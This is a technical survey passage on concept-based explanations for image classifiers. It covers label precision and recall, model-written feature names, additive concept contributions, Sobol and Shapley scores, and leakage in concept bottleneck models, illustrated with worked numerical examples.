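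*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures influence in roughly this way, by comparing a class's predicted probability when a concept is visible and when it is hidden. It represents the concept by a text vector from SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, so users don't need to collect example photos. The score for a whole dataset shrinks when the scores for single images are noisy. A low score can therefore mean that the concept hardly matters or that the method couldn't measure its influence reliably. The paper recommends comparing rankings, not values.

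"Positive influence and precision" does not seem to be an established pair of scores with its own formulas. Doumanoglou and colleagues come closest to combining the two. They used the longer-step score of Pfau and colleagues to draw diagrams of the concepts that push a scene classifier toward or away from a class. Some concepts with positive influence looked irrelevant to the scene, and they offer three possible explanations. The network may really respond to these concepts, as it was right only 56.5% of the time. The effect may be tiny, because the score counts only whether each effect is positive or negative and ignores its size. Or the concept may have the wrong name, because its detector doesn't predict it reliably. Only the last explanation concerns label precision, and a positive influence score can't distinguish it from the other two.

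### Label precision and recall

A detector here is anything that gives a yes or no for a concept, such as a CAV with a threshold or one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Let *A* be the set of images on which it fires and *C* the set of images that show the concept:

- Label precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| ÷ |*A*|
- Label recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| ÷ |*C*|

Precision falls when the detector fires on the wrong images, and recall falls when it misses the right ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why a unit's name should be checked with both scores. Its example has six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires on the dogs and the cat.

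| Proposed name | Label precision | Label recall | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Label precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", and label recall is the same for "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union (IoU), |*A* ∩ *C*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *C*|, is highest for "pet", the right name. But the most common way to check a name is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the name fits. This measures only label precision, so names that are too general still score well.

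Oikarinen and colleagues call label precision "recall" and label recall "precision", because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept's name as a prediction of it. Both conventions are valid, but a reader who compares two papers by these words alone may get the comparison backwards. They also tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or by adding extra ones. Either change should lower the score, but only five measures passed, including IoU and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

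Label precision also depends on how common the concept is, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector fires on 90% of the images with a concept and on 10% of those without it. Its label precision is 0.90 if half of the images show the concept, 0.50 if 10% do, and about 0.08 if 1% do.

The two kinds of precision get mixed up when a detector rather than a person decides which images satisfy a rule. Suppose a "grass" detector fires on 200 images, of which only 120 show grass. The classifier predicts "cow" for 72 of those 120, so the rule precision for real grass on these images is 0.60. The other 80 mostly show cows on bare ground, and the classifier predicts "cow" for 78 of them. The measured rule precision is therefore 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75, which is too high because the detector also responds to cows.

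Like a probe's accuracy, label precision can be high because of things that merely appear with the concept. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that a score for "curved beak" could come from cues to the species elsewhere in a bird photo. To test for this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split a probe's output into contributions from each position in the image. They compute the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the concept's outline, so a share of 0.3 would mean 70% came from outside it.

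### Testing names that a model wrote

Sparse autoencoders produce hundreds or thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a model that handles images and text, to name them. GPT-4.1 compared images that activate a feature with images that don't and wrote a short name for the difference. It then judged whether the name applied to each of up to 100 active and 100 inactive images it had not seen before. The paper's "precision" also treats the feature's activity as the truth, so it corresponds to label recall.

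One of their failures shows how much an average can hide. For the name "Old Wooden Interior Background", they report a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.43. An ordinary F1 score lies between precision and recall, so these figures must be averages over the active and the inactive images. They fit a name that applied to about 10% of the active images and to none of the inactive ones. That is a label precision of about 0.10, for a name with a reported precision of 0.76. (A name that applied to every active image and 90% of the inactive ones would give the same figures, but that is hard to believe of old wooden interiors.)

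When recall is averaged in this way over equal numbers of active and inactive images, it is the share of images that the name sorts correctly. With randomly chosen inactive images as the contrast, it was 67.5% for computer-generated faces, 69.2% for tissue samples and 70.6% for satellite images, compared with 50% for guessing. The names are informative, but many are poor. For 281 of the 512 face features, the F1 score was 0.75 or lower with both ways of choosing the contrast images.

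A wrong name can also get a high score. Meissen and colleagues show that if a detector tracks its true concept with an F1 score of φ, and the proposed name overlaps with that concept to a degree *c*, the measured score is about *c* × φ. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean that the name is right but the detector is mediocre (*c* = 1, φ = 0.8), or that the detector is perfect but the name is wrong (*c* = 0.8, φ = 1). In a check with known attributes, a detector for dark hair was named "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

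### Rules in an expert's vocabulary

Entomologists identify bees by rules. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but its body isn't fuzzy and its hind legs lack dense hair. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLUENT, a system that explains a classifier's prediction by choosing the best-supported rule from a list that experts wrote.

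For each rule, FLUENT multiplies two quantities. The first is how often images of the rule's class receive the label that the classifier gave. The second is how well the concept detectors' outputs fit the rule, given each detector's measured error rates and how common each concept is. FLUENT then divides each rule's product by the sum of the products for all rules to get the rule's "confidence".

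Suppose half of the images show sweat bees, which are green, and half show bumblebees, which aren't. The classifier outputs "sweat bee" for 90% of real sweat bees and 20% of bumblebees. The green detector fires on 80% of green bees and 10% of others. If the classifier outputs "sweat bee" and the detector fires, the sweat bee rule scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 and the bumblebee rule scores 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. The confidence in the sweat bee rule is 0.36 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.97. If the detector doesn't fire, both rules score 0.09 and the confidence drops to 0.5.

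This confidence measures how one rule compares with the others on the list for a single image, not the rule's precision or its measured success rate. The confidences add up to 1 even if no rule fits. With one network, the average confidence on bee photos was 0.967, but the chosen rule was correct for only 85.8% of them. The test was also lenient about what counted as correct, because it assumed that every bee shows all the features typical of its group.

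Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. For example, on computer-generated images, a weak classifier was right 39.0% of the time, while the chosen rule belonged to the right class 85.3% of the time. So for at least 46% of the images, the rule offered as an explanation belonged to a different class from the one the classifier predicted. This mismatch is useful for catching the classifier's mistakes, but the rule does not explain why the classifier made them.

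### A class score that counts features

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, use precision in yet another way, counting features instead of images. They train a sparse autoencoder together with a table that assigns its features to classes. The score of a class for an image is the share of the image's active features that belong to the class:

score = |*S* ∩ *F*| ÷ |*S*|

Here *S* is the set of active features and *F* the set assigned to the class. If an image activates 8 features and 6 of them are among the 40 assigned to "Siamese cat", the score is 0.75. Dividing by 40 would give the recall, 0.15. Stępień and colleagues avoid recall because training for it would push every Siamese cat photo to activate all 40 features, even those for details the photo doesn't show. Training applies the same idea with soft memberships between 0 and 1 in place of the sets. The score ignores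 how strongly each feature activates.

Choosing the class with the highest score classified 75% to 80% of ImageNet validation images correctly, depending on the variant. When the class labels were shuffled in training, accuracy fell to 0.1%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, with a table computed afterwards, reached 76%, so the special training isn't essential for classification. The special training made the assignments more stable, but the reconstruction of the original activations less accurate. Between 77% and 84% of the classes assigned to a feature in training were also assigned to it in a table computed from new images, compared with 68% for the ordinary autoencoder.

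The score completely explains its own classification, because the classification is just this count. That doesn't show that it explains any other classifier. The table also links features to classes, not to properties such as "blue eyes", so someone would still have to name the features and test those names.

### When the most important concept isn't in the picture

If an explanation gives "white throat" as the main reason for a prediction, the bird should have a white throat. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested how often this is true on CUB, a dataset of about 11,800 photos of 200 kinds of birds, with labels for 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

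The model was a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which replaces the end of a trained network with a step that people can interpret. Aysel and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and fitted a CAV for each concept. The dot product of an image's activation with a CAV gives the image's value for that concept, and a single linear layer predicts the species from the 112 values. For each image, they ranked the concepts by value × weight, where the weight connects the concept to the predicted species. Then they checked whether the top concepts were among the image's labels.

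| Ranking rule | Top concept present, correctly classified images | Top concept present, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Value × weight | 55.4% | 49.3% |
| Value alone | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Weight alone | 48.5% | 39.2% |

For the five concepts with the highest value × weight, the figures fell to 45.8% and 41.2%. In one image of an American redstart, the most important concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

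Ranking by value alone does much better, but it doesn't measure contribution to the prediction, because a concept with a high value and a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Value × weight does measure contribution, but the value is a dot product and can be negative, and a negative value times a negative weight is positive. "White throat" could therefore top the list because the model detected no white throat and this raised the score for redstart. For some of the missing concepts, the absence may be reasonable evidence for the prediction, but the list shows the concept as if it were present.

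This can't be the full explanation, because the concepts' maps were also usually strongest in the wrong places. Aysel and colleagues marked the twelfth of the image where each top concept's map was strongest and checked whether it contained the centre of the relevant body part. It did in 13.3% of cases, compared with about 8% expected by chance. When they marked half of the image, the figure was 59.0%, compared with 50% by chance.

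These results are for CAVs fitted to an already trained network, and Aysel and colleagues expect a bottleneck trained on concept labels for every image to do better. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) runs a similar test without such labels. GPT-4o judges which of the top contributing concepts are visible in the image, and precision is the share of those concepts it judges visible. This makes the test much cheaper, but GPT-4o's mistakes affect the result.

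### Directions that respond to several concepts

Suppose the direction named "white throat" also responds to white bellies, and either feature adds 2 to its value. A bird with a black throat and a white belly gets a value of 2. If white bellies are typical of its species, the linear layer gives this value a large weight, say 1.5, because training uses only the values, not the names. The contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. This may well be the largest contribution, in which case the explanation lists "white throat" for a bird with a black throat.

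The influence in this example is real, since setting the value to zero would lower the species' logit by 3, but the name is wrong. A test that removes the direction would therefore support the explanation, even though looking at the bird would show that the named concept is absent.

Correlated concepts can cause the same error. In an example from Aysel and colleagues, a hoof detector may fire on a cow whose hooves are out of sight, because hoofed animals also tend to have four legs and eat grass. Better example images can help, but not if the layer has no direction that represents white throats alone.

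Single channels often respond to many things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, had GPT-4o describe the image patches that most activate each channel of a ResNet152 and found an average of 13 distinct descriptions per channel. This count probably overstates how many things a channel responds to, because the prompt listed 13 aspects to consider, including colour, texture, shape and scene, and "brown", "furry" and "dog" can all describe one thing. They also compute an entropy score, which is near 0 if one description dominates and 1 if all are equally common. This score is more informative than the count, but it still treats different descriptions of the same thing as separate meanings.

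A simulation in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) shows how these errors affect the final explanation. A single concept separated two classes of simulated tissue slides, and a model learned to classify the slides from imperfect concept scores. The simulation measured how high the true concept ranked in the model's explanation. When the concept's detector scored a patch with the concept above a patch without it 75% of the time, but also responded to at least 15 irrelevant concepts, the average of 1 ÷ rank was 0.3 or less. Ranking third every time would give 0.33. Real detectors based on a vision-language model for pathology frequently responded to more than 50 other concepts at the same 75% level.

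## Combining concept scores to explain a prediction

A full explanation of a prediction names several concepts and gives each one an importance score. Combining the scores requires a common unit and a total they should add up to. TCAV scores and rule precisions have neither, because both are fractions of images. The logit can serve as the total, and the combination is exact if the only step between the chosen layer and the logit is a weighted sum.

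### An exact sum

Suppose the last layer before the output computes three numbers, and a zebra photo gives the activation (3, 2, 2.5). The network multiplies these by the weights (1, 1.5, −1), sums the products, and adds a bias of 0.2, which is the same for every image. The zebra logit is 3 + 3 − 2.5 + 0.2 = 3.7.

Now suppose the direction for stripes in this layer is (2, 0, 0), the one for grass is (0, 1, 1) and the one for water is (0, 0, 1). The activation is then exactly 1.5 times stripes plus 2.0 times grass plus 0.5 times water. A concept's weight is the dot product of its direction with the network's weights, which gives 2.0 for stripes, 0.5 for grass and −1.0 for water.

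| Concept | Value in this image | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Grass | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Water | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Bias | | | 0.2 |
| Zebra logit | | | 3.7 |

If the activation is Σ *u*ₖ*v*ₖ, the logit is Σ *u*ₖ(*v*ₖ · *w*) + *b*, where *u*ₖ is the value of concept *k*, *v*ₖ is its direction, *w* is the network's weights and *b* is the bias. Setting a concept to zero in this layer subtracts exactly its contribution, *u*ₖ(*v*ₖ · *w*), from the logit. For example, setting grass to zero lowers the logit by 1.0, whatever the other values are.

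Even an exact sum is easy to misread because, like a concept sensitivity, it concerns only one logit, while the prediction depends on all of them. If grass adds 1.0 to the zebra logit but 3.0 to the horse logit, it favors "horse" over "zebra" despite its positive contribution to the zebra logit.

A contribution also depends on what a value of zero means. If the average photo has a stripes value of 1.0 and an analyst measures stripes from that average, the value in this photo falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the contribution falls from 3.0 to 1.0. The other 2.0 moves into the bias. Stripes now seem to matter a third as much, although the network and its output haven't changed.

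### Why TCAV scores don't add up

Aslam and colleagues proved that the TCAV score of a single CAV at a layer like this is always 0 or 1. Stripes and grass have positive weights, so each gets a 1, while water gets a 0. The total of 2 is the number of concepts with positive weights. These scores can't be used to calculate 3.7, because they leave out the size of the weights and how much of each concept the photo shows.

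At earlier layers, TCAV scores can lie between 0 and 1, but they are still shares of images, so adding 0.9 for "striped" to 0.9 for "black and white" doesn't give a meaningful total. Such concepts can also overlap, in which case a sum would count the same effect twice. An additive explanation requires directions that together reconstruct the activation.

### Finding concepts that rebuild the activation

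*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several methods for discovering such directions solve versions of one problem. Each method starts with a table *A* of activations, with one row per image, and looks for concept directions *V* and concept values *U* that make *UV*ᵀ as close to *A* as possible, measured by squared error. The methods differ in the values and directions they allow.

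ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) cuts images of a class into segments of several sizes, fills in the area around each segment with a uniform colour and resizes the result to fit the network. It then groups the segments by their activations using K-means, a clustering algorithm, discards clusters that look like outliers and ranks the rest by TCAV score. Each segment belongs to exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows both stripes and grass counts as only one of them. The filling and resizing can also change how the network responds.

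Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) represents each activation as a mixture of concepts, with no negative values in the weights or the concept directions. Concepts therefore can't cancel each other, and they tend to correspond to recognisable parts. NMF suits the many layers whose outputs are never negative. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) applies NMF to feature maps and, like ACE, scores the concepts with TCAV.

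In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues apply NMF to random crops of the images that the network assigns to a class, including images it misclassifies, because they aim to explain the network, not the labels. If a concept seems to mix several things, they split it by taking the 10% of crops with the highest values for it and running NMF on those crops' activations in an earlier layer. For a new image, they keep the concept directions fixed and find the non-negative values that best reconstruct its activation. In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

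The unifying paper reports how closely these methods rebuild the activation in the last layer of ResNet50, a widely used classifier. The relative error was 0.66 for K-means and 0.57 for NMF. Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular directions but allows negative values, reached 0.54, though its directions changed much more when it ran on different subsets of the images. None of these errors is small, and if the concepts miss a part *e* of the activation, the logit contains an extra term *e* · *w* that belongs to no concept.

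A concept can be needed to reconstruct an activation without being important to the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photo of a St Bernard, where grass may be necessary to rebuild the activation but not help the network recognise the dog.

Some concepts may need more than one direction. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) gives each concept a subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few directions. It finds the subspaces by clustering the activations and keeping the main directions of variation within each cluster. A leftover part holds whatever lies outside all the subspaces. The parts add up to the activation, so at the last layer their contributions add up to the logit.

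Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, combine MCD with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, so that the concepts follow the objects' edges. They mask the rest of the image layer by layer inside the network instead of painting over it. In one of their examples, the discovered concepts have a completeness of 0.66, here calculated from how much of the final layer's weights they cover. The scores still add up exactly to the logit because the sum includes the leftover part. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain most of the prediction. For example, a logit of 3.7 could be split exactly into 1.0 for stripes and 2.7 for everything else.

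A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations by adding up directions, but it usually learns one dictionary for all classes, whereas ACE and CRAFT analyse each class separately. A "wheel" feature can therefore appear in explanations of both buses and bicycles. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature values. A larger λ leaves fewer active features, and so fewer directions to add up, but generally also increases the reconstruction error.

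### Sobol indices: scoring concepts that interact

At earlier layers, the rest of the network is not a weighted sum, so the effect of one concept can depend on the others. CRAFT handles this with total Sobol indices, which come from the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. It multiplies each concept's value by its own random number *m*ᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, runs the rest of the network and records the output *y*. After many such runs, the score of concept *i* is

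*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*y* | all *m*ⱼ with *j* ≠ *i*)] ÷ Var(*y*)

The numerator is how much the output varies with *m*ᵢ when the random numbers for all other concepts are held fixed, averaged over many settings of those numbers. The calculation uses no gradients, so it avoids the noise that gradients pick up far from the output. In CRAFT's deletion tests, ranking concepts this way did better than ranking them by TCAV scores.

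For the zebra photo, the variance due to each concept is proportional to its squared contribution, which is 9 for stripes, 1 for grass and 0.25 for water. Dividing by the total of 10.25 gives Sobol indices of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. Squaring exaggerates the lead of stripes. It also removes the sign, so the indices don't show that water lowers the logit, and a concept with a contribution of −2.0 would rank above grass.

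The indices don't always add up to 1, because each one includes all the interactions its concept takes part in. If the output is the product of two concepts with values of 1, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57, and their sum is about 1.14.

### Shapley values: sharing credit between concepts

ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead divides a fixed total among the concepts. The total is the completeness of the whole set of concepts, which here measures how much of the model's accuracy one can recover from their values. For any set of concepts *S*, a small extra network learns to rebuild the activation from those values alone, and the rest of the original network then classifies the result. Completeness compares the resulting accuracy with that of random guessing and of the original model:

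η(*S*) = (accuracy using *S* − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the rebuilt version is right 66% of the time. Completeness is then (0.66 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.8. The concept values contain enough information to recover most of the model's accuracy, but the model may not reach its answers through those concepts, since the extra network may use them differently.

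To divide the total, imagine adding the concepts one at a time in random order and noting how much each one raises the completeness when it arrives. A concept's Shapley value is its average gain over all orders. For *m* concepts, this is

*s*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *m*!] × [η(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − η(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain concept *i*. The values add up to the completeness of the whole set. With 20 concepts there are already more than a million sets, so in practice one has to estimate the sum from a sample.

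Averaging over orders matters when concepts are redundant. Suppose "striped" and "black and white" carry the same information, so that either one alone gives a completeness of 1. Removing one changes nothing while the other remains, so a score based on removal would be 0 for both. Adding either one to an empty set raises completeness to 1, so a score based on adding would give each full credit. Each concept comes first in half of the orders, where it adds 1, and second in the other half, where it adds 0, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

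But two concepts that work only as a pair also get 0.5 each:

| | Loss from removing one | Gain from adding one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either concept is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both concepts are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shapley values alone don't distinguish these cases, although the model would still work without one of the concepts in the first case and would fail in the second. Reporting the effects of removing and of adding a concept alongside its Shapley value does distinguish them. Shapley values also depend on how finely the concepts are divided. If there were a third redundant concept, such as "zebra-patterned", each of the three would get a third of the credit.

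None of this arises when the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the logit and the logit is the total being divided among them. Each concept then changes the logit by the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is its value times its weight. A concept's effect on accuracy can still depend on the order, even when the final layer is linear, because once one concept has given the correct class the highest logit, a second concept can't make the answer any more correct.

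### Why several methods tie at the last layer

Gradients, Sobol indices and Shapley values may rank the same concepts differently, so one would like to know which ranking is best. For concepts from the penultimate layer, the one just before the final weighted sum, Fel and colleagues proved that four methods get the best possible score on three measures of faithfulness. Each method works out simply for stripes in the zebra photo:

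- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the concept's value: 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient on the way from a value of 0 to 1.5. The gradient is 2.0 all the way, so the result is again 3.0.
- Occlusion sets the value to zero and records the drop in the logit, from 3.7 to 0.7, which is 3.0.
- RISE multiplies the values of the other concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the logit while stripes stay at full value. On average, half of the other contributions remain, so the result is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.25 = 3.45. The same calculation gives 2.45 for grass and 1.7 for water.

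The scores from RISE differ from the contributions, but the gaps between concepts are exactly half as large, so the ranking is the same.

Two of the measures, deletion and insertion, remove or add concepts in order of importance and track the logit. Removing stripes, then grass, then water takes the logit from 3.7 to 0.7, then −0.3, then 0.2. No other order gives a lower logit at any step, because the logit is a sum of contributions and removing the largest first lowers it fastest. The third measure removes random, equal-sized sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the total importance of the removed concepts. When importance equals contribution, the drop equals the total importance, so the correlation is 1.

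The gradient alone has no such guarantee. In a photo with a stripes value of 0.1, stripes contribute 0.2 and grass still contributes 1.0, but the gradient ranks stripes first because it doesn't depend on the concept values.

The proof is about the order of a given list of concepts. The tests start from the rebuilt activation, so they don't measure what the concepts miss. They also don't check the concepts' names, so a method could get a perfect score even if someone had labelled stripes "clouds". Experiments that remove concepts are needed to show how well the methods work at other layers.

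Many methods use only the penultimate layer because contributions are easy to compute there. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) argue in *CE-FAM* that this misses concepts from lower layers. For each concept, they choose the layer that best predicts it and overwrite the 20 most relevant channels, one after another, with an average value. The concept's contribution measures how far the class probability falls. This works at any layer, but the contributions may no longer add up to the output, and two concepts that share channels both get credit for the same fall.

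Scores for single images also allow a more informative summary of a class than one average per concept. Fel and colleagues record how often each concept is the most important one in an image, and how often the network classifies those images correctly. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The peel texture also explained why the network had classified an orange as a lemon.

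### Models that decide through concepts

Unlike the networks discussed so far, which were trained without concepts, a concept bottleneck model has concepts built in. One part predicts a value for each concept from the image, and a second part, often a single weighted sum, predicts the class from those values alone. A user can correct a wrong concept value and see how the prediction changes.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train one:

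- Independent training fits the concept part to concept labels and, separately, the class part to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits the concept part first, then fits the class part to its predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising λ × (concept error) + (class error), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Someone has to choose the concepts, and a list from an expert or a language model may lack what the task needs. For skin lesions, such lists have included "warm to the touch", which no photo can show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore take the concepts from a network that already performs the task. Their method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, has four steps:

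1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and drop features that hardly ever activate.
2. Have GPT-4.1 name the remaining features, much as Meissen and colleagues did, and merge those whose names mean nearly the same.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels from the network's activations, and then a weighted sum with few non-zero weights to predict the class.

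De Santis and colleagues included the last two steps, rather than using the autoencoder's features directly, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to. With the new layer, the labels for the name determine what the model learns, so the value should match the name more closely.

To keep explanations short, they count the fewest concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. In the zebra photo, stripes and grass make up 4.0 of 4.5, or 89%, so a third concept is needed and the count is three. They then tune the final layer until the average count is five. A single prediction can still use more than five concepts, and the smaller contributions left out of the count still affect it, although MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a limit of five concepts for each prediction.

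| Dataset | Original network | New method | Best earlier bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), accuracy | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 70.1% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new model's accuracy is fairly close to the original's, but that doesn't prove the two models work alike. The new model's sum explains its own predictions exactly, but it explains the original's predictions only to the extent that the two models do work alike.

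The explanations label a concept "NOT" when its value is negative, so they don't list a white throat for a bird without one. They can also help find mistakes. In one skin image, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

### FaCT: exact sums from earlier layers

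A weighted sum at the end still leaves the earlier steps unexplained. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier in which the contributions from any layer add up exactly to the output. It is built from a B-cos network, whose layers have no biases and multiply each ordinary output by a power of the cosine between the input and the layer's weights. For any one image, each layer's output is an exact weighted sum of its input, and the same is true of a whole stack of layers. The weights in these sums differ from image to image.

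They then insert a sparse autoencoder without encoder biases and pass only its reconstruction to the rest of the network, so no information bypasses the concepts. Each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's value is a sum of contributions from the pixels. In one photo of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. Inserting the autoencoder lowers accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos network.

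All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain the model's mistakes. When the model classified a basketball photo as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while two other concepts each contributed to only one.

Unlike the contributions in the zebra example, these do not equal the effect of removing a concept, because the weights depend on the input. Suppose a B-cos unit has weights (0.6, 0.8) and multiplies its ordinary output by the cosine. For the input (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If we set the second input to zero, the ordinary output is 1.8 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 1.08. It has dropped by 3.92, although the second input's contribution was only 3.2. The sum is therefore a correct account of how the network computed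 this output, but can't be used to predict the output without the concept. These contributions still did better than gradients and Sobol indices in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' deletion tests.

FaCT's dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which 8 to 32 can be active at each position in the image. User studies can test whether people are able to use such long sums.

### Leakage: exact sums with misleading names

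Even when a bottleneck model computes its prediction from concept values alone, it can still rely on information beyond the concepts, because the values can carry it. This is called leakage. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model can learn to encode clues about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the information about spread.

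Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a model gives stripes a value of 0.9 for zebras, 0.8 for tigers, 0.2 for horses and 0.1 for lions, and anything above 0.5 counts as striped. All four animals are then labeled correctly. But the value also identifies the animal, whereas the true label only separates zebras and tigers from horses and lions. Attributing the prediction "zebra" to stripes would therefore be wrong about what the model used, even though the arithmetic would be exact.

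To measure this, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The concept-task leakage of concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] ÷ *H*(*y*))

where *ĉ*ᵢ is the predicted value, *c*ᵢ the true label, *y* the class, *I* the mutual information and *H*(*y*) the total uncertainty about the class. If the four animals are equally common, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The true label for stripes provides 1 bit and the model's value provides 2, so the leakage is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A second score measures in the same way how much extra information two concepts carry about each other.

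Parisini and colleagues tested two models trained on computer-generated images of simple shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the classes with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should not reduce accuracy. One model was as accurate as a class part trained on the true concepts. The other was 67 percentage points less accurate, because its class part relied on information that the true concepts don't contain. Their training differed only in λ, which was ten times smaller for the second model, so concept errors counted for less.

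Across many models, concept-task leakage correlated with this kind of loss at 0.72 for birds but only 0.49 for skin lesions. The leakage score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't precisely predict how badly a given model will respond to corrections.

A newer benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), reports an average concept-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Each figure comes from one training run. A third design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since extra information in the concepts can't improve a prediction that doesn't use them.

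Other tests check for leakage without measuring information directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes concepts that should be of little use for predicting the class and checks whether their predicted values predict it better than their true labels do. In its example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the value for "young" and uses it to predict "male".

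De Santis and colleagues tested what happens when concept names are replaced with random words. One earlier method looks for a concept only in images of the classes it assigns the concept to. With random words, this method did about as well as the original network, using fewer than two concepts per prediction on average. A concept that occurs only in images of cardinals is in effect a cardinal detector, whatever its name. In the method De Santis and colleagues developed, real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts made up most of a prediction. With ten or more, real concepts and random words were about equally accurate.

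This happens because a weighted sum of many concept values can recover most of what the layer contains, even if the concepts are meaningless. The number of concepts only has to exceed about half the number of values in the layer. The bird model was just past that point, with 278 concepts for a layer of 512 values. Short explanations are easier to read and reduce leakage, but De Santis and colleagues found that random words still did much better than chance when explanations were short.

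The strictest remedy for leakage is to train the two parts independently and round each concept value to 0 or 1. The class part then can't use the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but rounding doesn't ensure that the model recognises the concept by the right features. Raising λ in joint training also helps, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never fell to zero and that λ values above about 10 often harmed training.

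*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model recognising reptiles without a concept for scales must either get that information some other way or make more mistakes. Independently trained models lost the most accuracy on bird photos as the list of concepts shrank. On this view, some leakage is harmless as long as the model still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests training models to predict the class well even when a user has supplied all the concepts.

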